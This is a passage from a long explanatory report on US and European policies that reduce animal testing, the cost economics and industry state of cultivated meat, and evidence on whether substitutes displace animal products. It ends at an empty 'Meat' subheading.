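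As of 5 December 2026, the rule had not taken effect. The FDA issued it as a direct final rule, a procedure for changes expected to be uncontroversial. The public can comment until 7 December. If anyone submits a significant adverse comment, the FDA will withdraw the rule and follow the ordinary process with a matching proposal it published at the same time. Otherwise, the rule will take effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest, according to Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026). Nexithon Technologies prematurely describes the word "animal" as already deleted.

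The FDA also launched a database of 25 examples of NAMs, taken from its published reviews. These examples could matter more than the new wording, because a company that can see which evidence reviewers accepted, and for what purpose, can better judge the risk of leaving out an animal study.

### The FDA Modernization Act 3.0

Congress has been considering a bill that would require the FDA to make almost the same change. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would give the agency one year to replace references to animal tests, data, studies, models and research with references to nonclinical ones. It lists 21 provisions to amend and also covers any others that need changing for consistency. It would add the 2022 definition to four sections of the regulations, and the new rule would take effect as soon as the FDA published it.

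The Senate passed its version, S. 355, on 16 December 2025, and the House passed H.R. 2821 on 20 July 2026. Both chambers must pass identical text before the bill can go to the president, and they had not done so by early December 2026. In November, the Beagle Freedom Project's *FDA Modernization Act* still listed the House vote as the latest step. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They have already had to do so once, after the Senate passed its *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* in the previous Congress.

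Now that the FDA has acted, the bill would mainly make the change more secure, because a hostile comment could not stop it and a later administration would find it harder to reverse. The bill's text does not stop companies from testing drugs on dogs, although the office of Rep. Vern Buchanan, one of the sponsors, says that it phases out animal testing and gives laboratory dogs a chance to find homes.

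The COMPACT Act, which members of both parties introduced in September 2026, would go much further and ban federal funding for biomedical experiments on live dogs and cats, according to CAARE's *A Major Week for Ending Animal Experiments*. The ban would not apply to companies that pay for their own experiments.

### The NIH, CDC and EPA

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, can influence animal use through its grants. In July 2025 it said it would stop issuing funding calls restricted to animal studies. In September 2026 it announced $88 million for ten construction projects to support research without animals (NIH, 2026). Many earlier awards from the same programme paid for facilities to develop animal models. The agency is also recruiting grant reviewers who understand non-animal methods, because a panel of animal researchers may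 lack the expertise to judge a proposal based on organ chips.

The announcement was one of more than 20 actions by the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They include the closure of the NIH's last in-house beagle laboratory, according to *Progress! Animal Testing Reduced Thanks to Federal Rule Changes* (Vázquez, 2026). Officials had already told CDC scientists in November 2025 to wind down research on monkeys. Both agencies stopped some of their own animal use, but neither decision restricts other laboratories.

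The EPA, which regulates pesticides and industrial chemicals, has set the most ambitious target. In 2019 its administrator, Andrew Wheeler, called for 30 per cent fewer studies on mammals by 2025 and none by 2035. He later said that a goal without deadlines "becomes meaningless", according to the Physicians Committee. By 2021 the agency had dropped the 2035 date from its plans, according to Species Unite's *EPA abandons target date for animal testing phase-out*. Lee Zeldin, the current administrator, restored the date in January 2026.

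The target is a policy, so the next administrator could drop it again. It also covers only mammals. NAVS (2026), a campaign group, objects that the EPA routinely uses dozens to hundreds of fish in a single test. If toxicologists replaced a rat study with one on young fish, the agency would move closer to its target while using more animals.

In June 2026 the EPA expanded its list of accepted alternatives for the first time in five years. NAVS counts 13 new methods, while E&E News' *Zeldin revives push to phase out animal testing* counts more than two dozen guidelines, models and other tools. In August the EPA (2026) announced two more methods, for judging the risks of inhaling or swallowing certain chemicals.

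| Measure | Place on the scale | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug law before 2022 | Required animal tests, in practice | Replaced |
| FDA Modernization Act 2.0 | Permits alternatives | In force since December 2022 |
| FDA roadmap and draft guidance | Prefer alternatives for some drugs | Not binding |
| FDA rule of September 2026 | Permits alternatives | Not yet in effect |
| FDA Modernization Act 3.0 | Permits alternatives | Not law |
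| NIH funding changes | Permit alternatives and help pay for them | Under way |
| NIH beagle closure and CDC monkey decision | End some in-house use | Adopted by the agencies |
| EPA list of accepted methods | Prefers alternatives | In use |
| EPA 2035 target | Would end tests on mammals | Policy goal |
| COMPACT Act | Would ban federal funding for dog and cat experiments | Proposed |

### Has animal use fallen?

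The United States doesn't count most of its laboratory animals. The Department of Agriculture publishes a yearly total for species covered by the Animal Welfare Act, but the Act doesn't cover fish, or mice, rats and birds bred for research. After campaigners sued the department to include the mice, rats and birds, Congress wrote their exclusion into the law in 2002. The official total was about 780,000 animals in 2018.

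Species Unite puts the true number at 25 million a year, while the laboratory-animal veterinarian Larry Carbone estimated in 2021 that American laboratories used about 111 million mice and rats. Carbone obtained figures from 16 large institutions, where mice and rats made up over 99 per cent of the mammals, and assumed that other laboratories were similar. His result depends heavily on that share. The total is 111 million if the 780,000 animals in the official count are 0.7 per cent of it, but only 26 million if they are 3 per cent. Animal use could have risen or fallen by a third since 2022, and no one could tell from these figures.

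The NIH is asking the institutions it funds whether they could report yearly numbers of all live vertebrates, including mice and rats, and what the benefits and burdens would be. Such reporting would be a large improvement, but the NIH has so far not required it.

Some evidence points to smaller declines. NAVS reports that the number of rodents in the care of one EPA research office fell from 466 in April 2025 to 41 by mid-November. The agency was also dismantling its main research division and cutting staff that year, so some of the decline may reflect less research rather than better substitutes. The EPA (2026) estimates that it spared 1,600 mice and rats by using other evidence to assess the cancer risks of two chemicals. This estimate is closer to a measure of displacement because it compares what happened with the tests the agency would otherwise have needed.

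Vázquez reports that the federal changes could spare hundreds of monkeys a year; American laboratories used about 68,000 monkeys in 2019. The changes could also spare more than a million horseshoe crabs. Companies bleed the crabs to test injected drugs for certain bacterial toxins, which make the blood clot. They usually return the crabs to the sea, though some die. Laboratories can now make the key ingredient without crabs, so this could become one of the larger substitutions by number of animals.

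#### Britain and the EU

Britain keeps much better records. Its Home Office counts procedures on all living vertebrates, including mice, rats and fish, and on octopuses and their relatives. Laboratories carried out about 2.6 million procedures in 2001, 4.14 million in 2015 and 2.64 million in 2024, a fall of 36 per cent since 2015.

Since 1986, British law has required ministers to refuse a licence for animal work if another method is reasonably practicable. Because this rule was in force throughout, it cannot by itself explain why the total number of procedures rose so much and then fell. Most of the rise came from genetically altered mice, because the Home Office counts breeding such an animal as a procedure even if nobody experiments on it. Genetic modification had created a new use for mice, as hydrogenation had for whales.

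Scientists later needed to breed fewer of these mice, which accounts for much of the decline. Substitutes probably contributed too. In 2019 the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large genetics centre near Cambridge, decided to close its animal facility, partly because its scientists were using more cell lines and organoids.

The EU and Norway together used roughly eight to nine million animals a year in the early 2020s, with no steady decline. A few large fish studies can change the total considerably from one year to the next. These yearly counts leave out animals that laboratories breed and then kill without using. The European Commission counted 12.6 million of those in 2017, more than the number used in experiments.

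#### Regulatory tests and basic research

The FDA's rule and the EPA's target mainly concern regulatory tests, which companies run to show that a product is safe or works as intended. In the EU, these tests account for less than a fifth of the animals used, and basic and applied research accounts for about seven-tenths. American proportions may differ, but the two measures probably don't affect most animal research.

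Suppose a country uses 10 million animals a year, 1.8 million of them in regulatory tests. If new rules halve regulatory use, the total falls by 9 per cent. An 11 per cent rise in the other 8.2 million would cancel that reduction. Grants probably influence basic research more than safety rules do, so the NIH's decisions are potentially the most important of the American measures, even though they are the hardest to place on the scale.

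### Why the changes have support

Supporters mostly give practical reasons. The FDA wants to use data from human biology to bring safe drugs to market sooner, and Buchanan emphasises getting treatments to families faster. Buddy Carter, who introduced the House bill, also cites animal welfare. Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter’s bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026) quotes his call for a system that is "more modern, effective, and humane".

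Borst (2026), in *EPA revives goal to end animal testing by 2035*, reports that the EPA's target has brought together chemical industry groups, animal-rights activists and supporters of the "Make America Healthy Again" movement. These groups can have different reasons for wanting animal tests to end. A chemical company, for example, may simply want faster and cheaper approvals.

Support for these rule changes is poor evidence of a shift in moral views because they require so little of anyone. The Senate passed its bill by unanimous consent, and Buchanan's office says the House did the same, which would be surprising if the bill forced companies to give up tests they considered essential. The EPA's deadline required more, and the agency abandoned it within two years because, according to Borst, the Biden administration preferred flexibility. The COMPACT Act would be a better test of how much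 Congress is willing to sacrifice, since it would stop some publicly funded research that has no substitute.

Moral objections have still helped produce the changes. Campaigners lobbied for the 2022 Act and then complained that the FDA was ignoring it, and the Physicians Committee pressed the EPA to restore its deadline. Public funding for new methods also resembles Revlon's grant to Rockefeller University, but the money comes from taxpayers, and many of the politicians involved have other reasons for wanting the research.

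### What worries researchers

Toxicologists and research advocates told Chemistry World, in *Environment agency vow to end animal testing in US by 2035*, that the EPA's timetable was premature because the agency had set a date without knowing when adequate substitutes would exist. If toxicologists still cannot reproduce a long-term cancer or fertility study without animals in 2035, the EPA will have to miss its target, approve chemicals with less evidence, or refuse to approve them.

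Groups representing drug companies and laboratory-animal specialists want to keep animal tests as an option for cancer drugs, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*. Some of these groups have a financial or professional interest in animal research. But drug companies also have good reason to want cheaper tests, so their reluctance to give up animal tests deserves some weight.

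Rise for Animals complains of a double standard. The FDA's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, speaks of using animal studies when "appropriate" but alternatives when "validated", although animal tests never had to pass comparable validation. This is a fair criticism, especially since some animal tests agree poorly with one another. Still, regulators have decades of experience with how volunteers fared in trials that followed animal studies, and much less with trials that didn't. A reviewer who accepts a new test too early may expose volunteers to a dangerous drug, and the harm will be easy to trace to that decision. If the reviewer asks for an unnecessary monkey study, it harms the monkeys and costs the company money, but few other people will hear about it.

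## Can cultivated meat be made as cheaply as meat from slaughter?

Drug companies may face regulators who want them to use animals, but restaurants don't, so a meat substitute mainly has to win over buyers, and its price matters more. Cultivated meat still costs buyers more than ordinary meat. One American company now sells a blend of cultivated chicken and plant ingredients at about the price of premium organic chicken. Matching the price of ordinary chicken would probably take much larger factories than any now operating, and engineers disagree about whether those would be cheap enough to run.

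### How companies make it

A technician first takes living cells from an animal, usually by removing a small piece of tissue. Posch (2026) calls this the easy part in *What Happened To The Cultivated Meat Revolution?* Guerrero and Guth (2026) report in *Lab-grown meat backed by chef Thomas Keller* that Upside Foods, the California company that sells the blended chicken, started from a single egg.

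Satellite cells, which repair damaged muscle, can turn into muscle fibres, but they need a surface to cling to and multiply poorly when they float freely. Fibroblasts, which come from connective tissue, are less like muscle but easier to grow in a large tank. They cope better with stirring and with changes in oxygen and acidity, according to *Cell sources and engineering strategies for cultured meat production*.

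Most cells from an animal's body can divide only a limited number of times. Companies therefore look for a cell line that can divide indefinitely, because of either a chance mutation or genetic engineering, and freeze a stock of it. *Innovations, Challenges, and Regulatory Pathways in Cultured Meat for a Sustainable Future* gives 10 trillion cells as enough for a tonne of meat, grown from about 10,000 cells in 30 doublings. That number of cells seems too low. An animal cell of the kind companies grow weighs roughly three billionths of a gram, so 10 trillion would weigh about 30 kilograms, and a tonne would take another five doublings.

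The cells grow in a liquid called the medium, which contains sugar, amino acids, vitamins and salts. It also contains growth factors, proteins that cause cells to divide. For decades researchers got these from fetal bovine serum, which comes from the blood of fetuses taken from pregnant cows at slaughter. The serum works with many kinds of cell, but its quality varies and it can account for over 60 per cent of the cost of the medium, according to *Chicken Embryo Extract Remodeling of Extracellular Matrix Sustains Self-Renewal and Differentiation*. Many producers now use growth factors made by microbes instead. In a survey for *Towards Cost-Effective and Sustainable Media Formulations for Terrestrial and Aquatic Cellular Agriculture*, six of seven suppliers said their media contained no animal ingredients.

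A bioreactor is a tank that keeps the medium warm, stirred and supplied with oxygen. Cells do badly if they are spread too thinly, so technicians start them in a small vessel and move them through a series of larger ones. Drug companies usually make each vessel about four times the size of the last. At that rate, going from 5 litres to about 20,000 takes six steps.

Cells that grow loose in a tank produce meat closer to mince than to steak. To make a thicker cut, companies can grow cells on a scaffold, an edible structure that holds them in place. According to FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026), the Israeli company Aleph Farms uses a scaffold made of plant protein, while Upside grows its chicken without one. Posch points out that real muscle also contains connective tissue and changes with exercise, which makes a convincing steak much harder to make than a nugget.

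At harvest, workers separate the cells from the liquid, rinse them and mix in any other ingredients. Upside adds soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil.

### Which animals are still needed?

If a cell line stays healthy, one animal or egg could in principle supply a company indefinitely. Companies still need new donors to develop other products or to replace cells that stop dividing. Some laboratories still use serum, and some of its replacements are also made from animals. *Chicken Embryo Extract Remodeling*, for example, tests the use of chicken embryo extract to help grow muscle cells.

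Cortale is right that cultivated meat still starts from animals, but it needs only a few donors, whereas Americans eat roughly eight billion chickens each year. Serum is a more serious problem, because a company that used it in large tanks would continue to depend on slaughterhouses.

### What determines the cost

The medium has usually been the largest expense. *Scaling Cultured Meat* puts it at 55 to 95 per cent of the total cost, while *MuSC cultivation for cultured meat production* reports estimates of around half or more of variable operating costs in some scenarios. The range is wide because growth factors can be very expensive. *Scaling Cultured Meat* cites a model by Risner and colleagues in which the growth factor FGF2 costs $2.05 million a gram and the meat costs $400,000 a kilogram. That implies about a fifth of a gram of FGF2 per kilogram of meat, so at $100 a gram FGF2 would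 add only $20 to the cost of a kilogram. The article also says halving the price of growth factors could cut costs up to tenfold, which is impossible because halving the price of some ingredients can at most halve the total.

The medium in which the cells grow has become much cheaper. *Nutritional, Ethical and Ecological Aspects of Cultured Meat* gives a historical price of about €175 a litre for medium with serum, and reports that the British pet-food company Meatly has reached $0.30 a litre and expects to reach $0.02 on an industrial scale. *Exploring cost reduction strategies for serum free media development* reports that another company, Believer Meats, has a serum-free medium at $0.63 a litre, partly because it replaced albumin, an expensive protein.

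These prices are hard to compare without knowing how much meat a litre of medium produces. Animal cells are roughly a sixth to a fifth protein, so a litre that yields 50 grams of cells must supply at least 8 to 10 grams of amino acids. At $0.02 a litre, the company could pay no more than $2 to $2.50 a kilogram for the amino acids, even if everything else in the medium were free. A weaker medium could easily cost $0.02 a litre, but the company would need more of it to produce the same amount of meat.

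Cell density, the weight of cells in each litre at harvest, determines how much meat a tank can produce per batch. As cells multiply, they use up oxygen and release lactate and ammonia, which slow their growth. Faster stirring delivers more oxygen but can damage the cells. Faster growth also increases output, because a tank that finishes a batch in five days can produce twice as much in a year as one that takes ten.

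Slow growth also makes sterility expensive. An animal cell typically takes about a day to divide, while some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, so a few bacteria can quickly take over a tank and force the operator to throw away the batch. Keeping bacteria out of a large plant requires costly equipment, and the price of the meat has to cover it.

### A worked example

Suppose a plant has 100,000 litres of tank space and cost $60 million to build. It runs 40 batches a year, each yielding 50 grams of cells per litre, for a total of 200,000 kilograms. Medium costs $1 a litre, and the plant fills its tanks once per batch, using 4 million litres a year. Each year it also pays investors a tenth of the construction cost and spends $2 million on labour, energy and everything else.

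The annual cost is then $4 million for medium, $6 million for the plant and $2 million for the rest. Over 200,000 kilograms of meat, that is $20, $30 and $10 a kilogram, for a total of $60. These inputs are illustrative, but they can be varied one at a time.

| Change | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| None | $60 |
| Medium costs half as much | $50 |
| Plant costs half as much to build | $45 |
| Cells grow twice as fast | $40 |
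| Each litre yields twice as many cells | $30 |
| Contamination ruins one batch in ten | $67 |

Doubling the yield has the largest effect because it spreads every cost over twice as much meat. But a medium that feeds twice as many cells would probably cost more. If it cost twice as much, the result would be $40.

However, the price of medium can matter more than cell density over time, because it can fall much further. At €175 a litre, medium alone would cost €3,500 for each kilogram in this example. Companies have reduced its price several hundredfold, and no company could raise cell density that much. Once medium costs about a dollar a litre, the tanks and buildings matter at least as much to the total cost.

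Larger plants can lower costs. Engineers often assume that a plant with ten times the capacity costs only about four times as much to build. If labour and energy costs also rose fourfold, the cost in the example would fall from $60 to $36. Combining the larger plant with cheaper medium and doubled yield would lower it to $13, which no single improvement achieves. However, the company would have to finance the large plant before knowing whether the cells would grow as well in it.

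### Why the cost models disagree

The best-known pessimistic estimate is in *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat*, by the engineering consultant David Humbird (2021). He argues that slow growth, inefficient use of nutrients, waste products and cell damage from stirring will limit tank size and cell density. He also expects sterile factories, amino acids and growth factors to remain expensive. His two main designs would produce cells for about $37 and $51 a kilogram, and he concludes that the products would probably be unaffordable as food.

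The same year, the Dutch consultancy CE Delft published a much more optimistic model for the animal-welfare group GAIA and the Good Food Institute, a think tank that promotes alternatives to meat. CE Delft estimated that a plant making 10,000 tonnes a year could bring the cost down to about $6 a kilogram by 2030.

In 2024, Pasitka and colleagues, some of them from Believer Meats, modelled the cost of cultivated chicken, based partly on their own experiments with chicken cells. They used a filter that kept the cells in the tank while fresh medium replaced the old, and harvested some of the cells every day for 20 days. The cells reached a density of about 430 grams per litre. They calculated that a 50,000-litre plant could produce chicken at $6.20 a pound, or nearly $14 a kilogram.

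| Model | Cost per kilogram | Important assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Humbird, 2021 | $37–51 | Strict sterility, costly purified nutrients, limits on density |
| CE Delft, 2021 | About $6 by 2030 | Cheap food-grade nutrients, efficient cells, patient investors |
| Pasitka and colleagues, 2024 | About $14 | Laboratory density continues in large tanks, medium at $0.63 a litre |

Some of the disagreement is about finance. CE Delft's cheapest case assumes that investors will wait much longer than usual to get their money back. In the worked example, recovering the $60 million over 30 years without interest would add $10 to the cost of each kilogram, but recovering it over four years would add $75. Commercial investors are unlikely to accept the 30-year, interest-free terms, though a government might.

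The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether producers can move beyond the drug industry's methods. Humbird modelled companies making meat roughly as drug companies grow cells, with some improvements. CE Delft assumed that producers could buy food-grade ingredients and get more from their cells. *Environmental Impacts of Cultured Meat* lists the requirements that the published cost models share: cells that grow more densely than the drug industry's best, much larger tanks, protection against viruses as well as bacteria, and a far larger supply of cheap amino acids. The requirements are therefore fairly similar across the models, but there is less agreement about how likely producers are to meet them.

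The best evidence that high density is possible comes from Pasitka and colleagues, who measured it in small vessels. Oxygen is much harder to distribute evenly through a large vessel, so their result weakens Humbird's case but doesn't refute it.

In 2026 the consultancy Arthur D. Little suggested that cultivated meat was approaching price parity with conventional meat. Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?*, reports the firm's view that a cost below €10 a kilogram would be roughly comparable with conventional meat, and that the cost of growth medium was falling towards €0.20 a litre. The firm sells advice to companies that may want to enter new markets, so it has an interest in the claim. Its definition of parity is also generous. Beef cost €7.60 a kilogram in February 2026, so cultivated meat at €10 would be nearly a third more expensive, and chicken is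 usually cheaper than beef.

### What companies have achieved

Mark Post, a scientist at Maastricht University, presented the first cultivated burger in 2013. The 142-gram burger cost about €250,000. Fortune (2017) reported that Upside, then called Memphis Meats, was producing meat for $18,000 a pound in 2016 and about $2,400 a pound in 2017, which is still more than $5,000 a kilogram. These are costs of meat actually produced rather than projections.

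More recent figures are harder to interpret. Post's company, Mosa Meat, announced in December 2025 that it had cut its costs by a factor of 100,000, which would bring the original burger to about €18 a kilogram. The American company Wildtype puts the cost of inputs for its salmon below $10 a pound, or $22 a kilogram, but that excludes some production costs. Upside's chief executive, Uma Valeti, claims to have cut costs by 99.99 per cent in under a decade. Starting from $18,000 a pound, that would give $1.80 a pound, which is hard to reconcile with his view that parity with ordinary chicken still requires larger tanks. He may be using a different starting point or counting only some of the costs.

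In November 2026 Upside began selling its new chicken to eight California restaurants, as well as university and company canteens. Valeti says the price to these customers is comparable to that of premium organic chicken (Ataman 2026, *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*). VegNews' *You Can Now Order $19 Lab-Grown Korean Fried Chicken Starting This Week* lists dishes from $12. Ordinary diners can now buy the product, which is real progress, but these prices may not cover the cost of making it, because a company with investors' money can sell at a loss.

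The plant ingredients also lower the cost. Cultivated cells are the largest ingredient after water, but Valeti gives their share only as a double-digit percentage (Jendrischik 2026, *Upside Foods*). If cells made up 20 per cent of the blend and cost $60 a kilogram, and the rest cost $2 a kilogram, the ingredients would cost $13.60 a kilogram. A company could therefore match the price of organic chicken while its cells were still far from cheap. Valeti expects to match the price of ordinary chicken only with tanks of 50,000 to 100,000 litres.

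### The industry in late 2026

More than 140 companies were developing cultivated meat or seafood, or ingredients for them, at the end of 2025, according to the Good Food Institute. Few have permission to sell anything.

| Place | Products with approval |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Chicken from GOOD Meat since 2020; Vow's quail; Aleph Farms' steak since 2026 |
| United States | Chicken from Upside and GOOD Meat since 2023; Mission Barns' pork fat and Wildtype's salmon since 2025; a second Upside chicken |
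| Israel | Aleph Farms' steak |
| Australia | Vow's quail |
| United Kingdom | Meatly's chicken, for pets only |
| European Union | None |

Approval doesn't always mean that people can buy the product. Aleph Farms plans to introduce its steak in Singapore restaurants in 2027 (Chakraborty, 2026, *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval*). Some American states, including Florida and Texas, have banned cultivated meat.

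Companies seldom disclose how much they sell. Upside says its plant can make more than a million pounds a year, about 450 tonnes, using several tanks of over 20,000 litres each. Fox (2026), in *Cultivated chicken moves closer to mass production*, notes that this is capacity, not verified output. The figure is plausible if the product is mostly plants and water. With four 20,000-litre tanks and 25 batches a year, Upside would need to harvest about 45 grams of cells per litre if cells made up 20 per cent of the product, or 225 grams if they made up all of it.

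The plant is still tiny compared with the chicken industry. A million pounds is the meat from about 200,000 chickens, at five pounds each, which Americans eat in about 13 minutes. If only a fifth of the product is chicken cells, the plant could replace less than three minutes of that consumption, and only if people would otherwise have eaten chicken.

Investment in cultivated meat and seafood fell from about $1.3 billion in 2021 to $900 million in 2022, $226 million in 2023 and $139 million in 2024, according to the Good Food Institute. Upside has raised more than $600 million and is seeking more to build a larger plant.

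Several companies have closed. Believer Meats built a large factory in North Carolina but stopped operating in late 2025, soon after receiving American approval. By June 2026 Upside was interested in buying the factory, according to Harvey's *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats* (2026). In December, the bioreactors of GOOD Meat, the first company in the world to sell cultivated meat, were facing auction, according to Protein Report's *Planted secures €20 million EIB loan; Good Protein raises CA$128 million* (2026).

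### Has the technology failed, or only the companies?

Bruce Friedrich, who founded the Good Food Institute, thinks the companies' troubles are weak evidence against the technology. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026), he accepts that companies have failed, approvals have taken years and money for factories has been very hard to find, but he argues that the science looks better every year. He writes that if cultivated meat never reaches price parity, the reason will be poor execution.

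Friedrich has plenty of evidence of progress. In October 2016 he and a friend shared a single nugget that he guesses cost $15,000. In March 2025 more than 60 people in Washington ate a five-course dinner with cultivated meatballs and salmon. When Post held the first scientific conference on the subject in 2015, his colleagues from medicine and ordinary meat science gave 19 of the 21 scientific talks, because hardly anyone worked on cultivated meat. Tanks have also grown since 2018, when *Bringing cultured meat to market* reported that, in published work, researchers had grown the relevant stem cells only in vessels of up to 5 litres.

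Friedrich also quotes Zak Weston of Food System Innovations, who has reviewed cost analyses from five companies. Weston says that with their current cells and media, the companies could match or beat the price of the meat they aim to replace if they produced in commercial-scale plants. The companies haven't published the analyses, so outsiders can't check the assumptions. The main dispute is over what would happen in plants of that size, where Humbird argued that cells would perform worse and sterility would cost more.

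Critics say that companies have repeatedly broken their promises. Erin Somers wrote about the industry for Harper's in August 2026, and the Guardian reprinted her article in November as *Lab-grown meat was supposed to save the world. What happened?* The blog post *a cheap, mendacious world* quotes a passage in which Somers looks at an abandoned car park and wonders whether cultivated meat is so hard to find because it doesn't exist. She connects the possible collapse of Believer with a wider American suspicion that new technologies are frauds. Upside's launch later in November is fairly good evidence that the meat exists, but it doesn't resolve her complaint that the public was promised far more than it received.

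The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) gives a more economic explanation. It quotes the Financial Times, which blames high costs, slow regulation, sceptical consumers and the difficulty of scaling laboratory methods up to industrial production. The article's figure of more than $5 billion invested in 2021 covers all alternative proteins, so it doesn't measure how much cultivated meat has lost.

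Believer's closure doesn't show that its cells grew badly. A company can fail even though its technology works, as many early car makers did, and approval delays can use up a start-up's money before it sells anything. But Friedrich separates finance from technology too sharply. Investors may be refusing to fund factories partly because they doubt the cells will perform in them. If they demand quick repayment to cover that risk, the meat becomes more expensive, as the worked example shows.

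Some of the reasons for pessimism in 2021 have clearly weakened. Growth media appear to be much cheaper, and Upside has tanks as large as those in Humbird's model. There is much less evidence on cell density, contamination and the full cost of running a plant, because companies keep these figures secret. Independent figures from a year of production at Upside would be more useful than another projection.

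### Forecasts of output

Early predictions by people in the industry were too optimistic. In 2016 Valeti expected to sell cultivated beef, pork and chicken within a few years, and he expected most meat in shops to be cultivated within 20, according to McGraw Center's *The Revolution That Died on Its Way to Dinner*. American sales began in 2023, with chicken only. His longer forecast runs until 2036, but capacity would have to grow many thousandfold in ten years to meet it.

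The consultancy Kearney predicted in 2019 that cultivated meat would supply 35 per cent of the world's meat by 2040. In 2022 GOOD Meat announced plans for ten 250,000-litre tanks, which together with its other equipment were to produce about 30 million pounds of meat a year, but it never built them. The same year, the research group Rethink Priorities published forecasts of limited production through 2050, and events so far are closer to that view.

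Newer forecasts vary widely. Fox suggests that cultivated meat could compete with cheaper conventional meat within about a decade and overtake it worldwide in the second half of the century. According to FoodNavigator's *China's cultivated meat push faces consumer reality* (2026), the consultancy Systemiq describes a future in which China leads a new bio-based industry by 2050 and cultivated meat eventually provides about half of the country's protein. This is a scenario rather than an observed sales trend. China has the means to finance factories that private investors won't, and its government wants to import less food. If China made cultivated meat succeed for that reason, concern for animals would have little to do with the final push, although people with moral objections to slaughter, including Valeti, helped to develop the technology.

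Advanced AI might make all of these dates irrelevant. Companies already use AI to search for cheaper media. The French company Gourmey and its partner DeepLife are building a digital model of growing cells to run thousands of virtual experiments before testing the best recipes in tanks. A much more capable AI might design cells that grow faster, tolerate more waste and need fewer growth factors. Each of these changes would improve several inputs in the worked example.

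Some animal advocates argue that AGI would do more than speed up research. If it could replace human labour and judgement in every field, it might also build the factories and transform the economy and politics that now hold the industry back. They therefore consider it unrealistic to forecast better science while assuming that investors, regulators and farming lobbies stay as they are today, because those might change as much as the science.

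That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts for 2050, but it doesn't establish that cultivated meat will win. Cells take time to grow, and even a well-designed plant has to be built and tested. AI could also make slaughtered meat cheaper, by helping to breed chickens that need less feed or to run farms and slaughterhouses with fewer workers. To reach parity, the price of cultivated meat would have to fall faster than the price of chicken.

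## Do people eat fewer animals when substitutes are on sale?

A substitute that matched the price of chicken would spare chickens only if the people who bought it ate less chicken. Experience with products already in shops suggests that people who buy plant-based milk drink somewhat less cow's milk. The evidence that plant-based meat replaces meat is weaker, and in experiments most people choose beef even when the alternative costs the same. Cultivated meat also faces laws that forbid its sale at any price.

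### The displacement rate

The displacement rate is the fall in animal product consumed for each unit of substitute consumed, compared with what people would have consumed without the substitute. Suppose a town ate 1,000 kg of meat last year and would have eaten 1,100 kg this year because incomes are rising. Shops start selling a substitute, and the town buys 100 kg of it and 1,060 kg of meat. That is 40 kg less meat than expected, so the rate is 0.4, even though meat sales rose. The other 60 kg of the substitute replaced beans, cheese or pasta, or was extra food.

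A rate of 1 means every kilogram of substitute replaces a kilogram of meat, and a rate of 0 means it replaces none. The rate can be negative if cheap veggie burgers bring families to a restaurant where the parents order beef. It can also exceed 1 if the substitute helps someone give up meat altogether.

The number of animals spared depends on which meat people stop eating. At five pounds of meat per bird, 40 kg of chicken comes from about 18 chickens, while 40 kg of beef is roughly a sixth of the meat from one steer.

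### York's displacement paradox

Richard York, who argued that petroleum did not save the whales, published a similar study of meat, *Troublesome Trends in Meat Consumption*, in 2021. He used international data from 1961 to 2013 to test whether people who eat more of one kind of meat eat less of another. Over that period, world poultry consumption per person rose fivefold, and consumption of fish and other seafood doubled. York found that the growth in poultry had no noticeable effect on consumption of other meats, and that the growth in seafood had no effect on consumption of meat from land animals.

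He calls this a displacement paradox, because a product that could replace an established one adds to total consumption instead. He had earlier found a similar pattern with renewable energy and fossil fuels, and with farmed and wild-caught fish. He attributes it mainly to the way modern economies are structured to grow and to the political influence that large industries can use to protect themselves.

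Lower prices can also undo some of the displacement. In the University of Oregon's *Study: Pushing chicken and fish doesn't cut into beef*, York gives the example of motorists who drive less to save fuel. If enough of them do so, petrol becomes cheaper and other people drive more. The same can happen with meat. If a 1 per cent fall in price leads farmers to produce s per cent less and buyers to want d per cent more, each kilogram that some buyers give up reduces production by s/(s + d) of a kilogram. If s is 1.2 and d is 0.8, this fraction is 0.6. So if buyers of a substitute eat 40 kg less meat, production falls by only 24 kg, because the lower price leads other people to eat 16 kg more.

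In *Yes, alternative proteins do displace demand for animal products*, an article for the Vegan Society, Couture and Bryant reply to critics who point to rising meat sales that sales might have risen even more without substitutes. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on rising totals alone, but York compared many countries over time, so countries where poultry grew slowly give some idea of what would have happened elsewhere without that growth.

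Those countries also differ in other ways that affect how much meat people eat. As people become richer and buy refrigerators, they can eat more of both chicken and beef, which could hide any tendency for chicken to replace beef. Researchers can adjust for income, but they can't measure everything that raises a country's demand for meat.

York's study is also about substitution in general, since the substitutes it examines, poultry and fish, are animals. A plant-based burger might displace more beef than chicken does, because it is designed to go in the same bun as a beef burger, whereas roast chicken and beef stew are different meals. If chicken had fully replaced beef, people would have eaten no less meat and farmers would have killed far more animals.

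### What shoppers do

#### Milk

The clearest evidence of displacement comes from milk. Couture and Bryant cite a 2023 study by the economist Peter Slade, who found that each extra gallon of non-dairy milk sold was associated with a drop of 0.43 to 0.6 gallons in dairy milk sales. The study covered only milk that households bought to take home, so it left out cafés, where many people drink oat or almond milk.

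Slade also found that non-dairy milk explained only a small part of the decline in dairy milk. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture had reached a similar conclusion in *Are Plant-Based Analogues Replacing Cow's Milk in the American Diet?* (2020). Between 2013 and 2017, the rise in sales of plant-based milk was only a fifth as large as the fall in sales of cow's milk. At Slade's displacement rate, plant-based milk would account for roughly a tenth of that fall. Americans had been drinking less milk for decades before almond milk became popular.

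#### Meat

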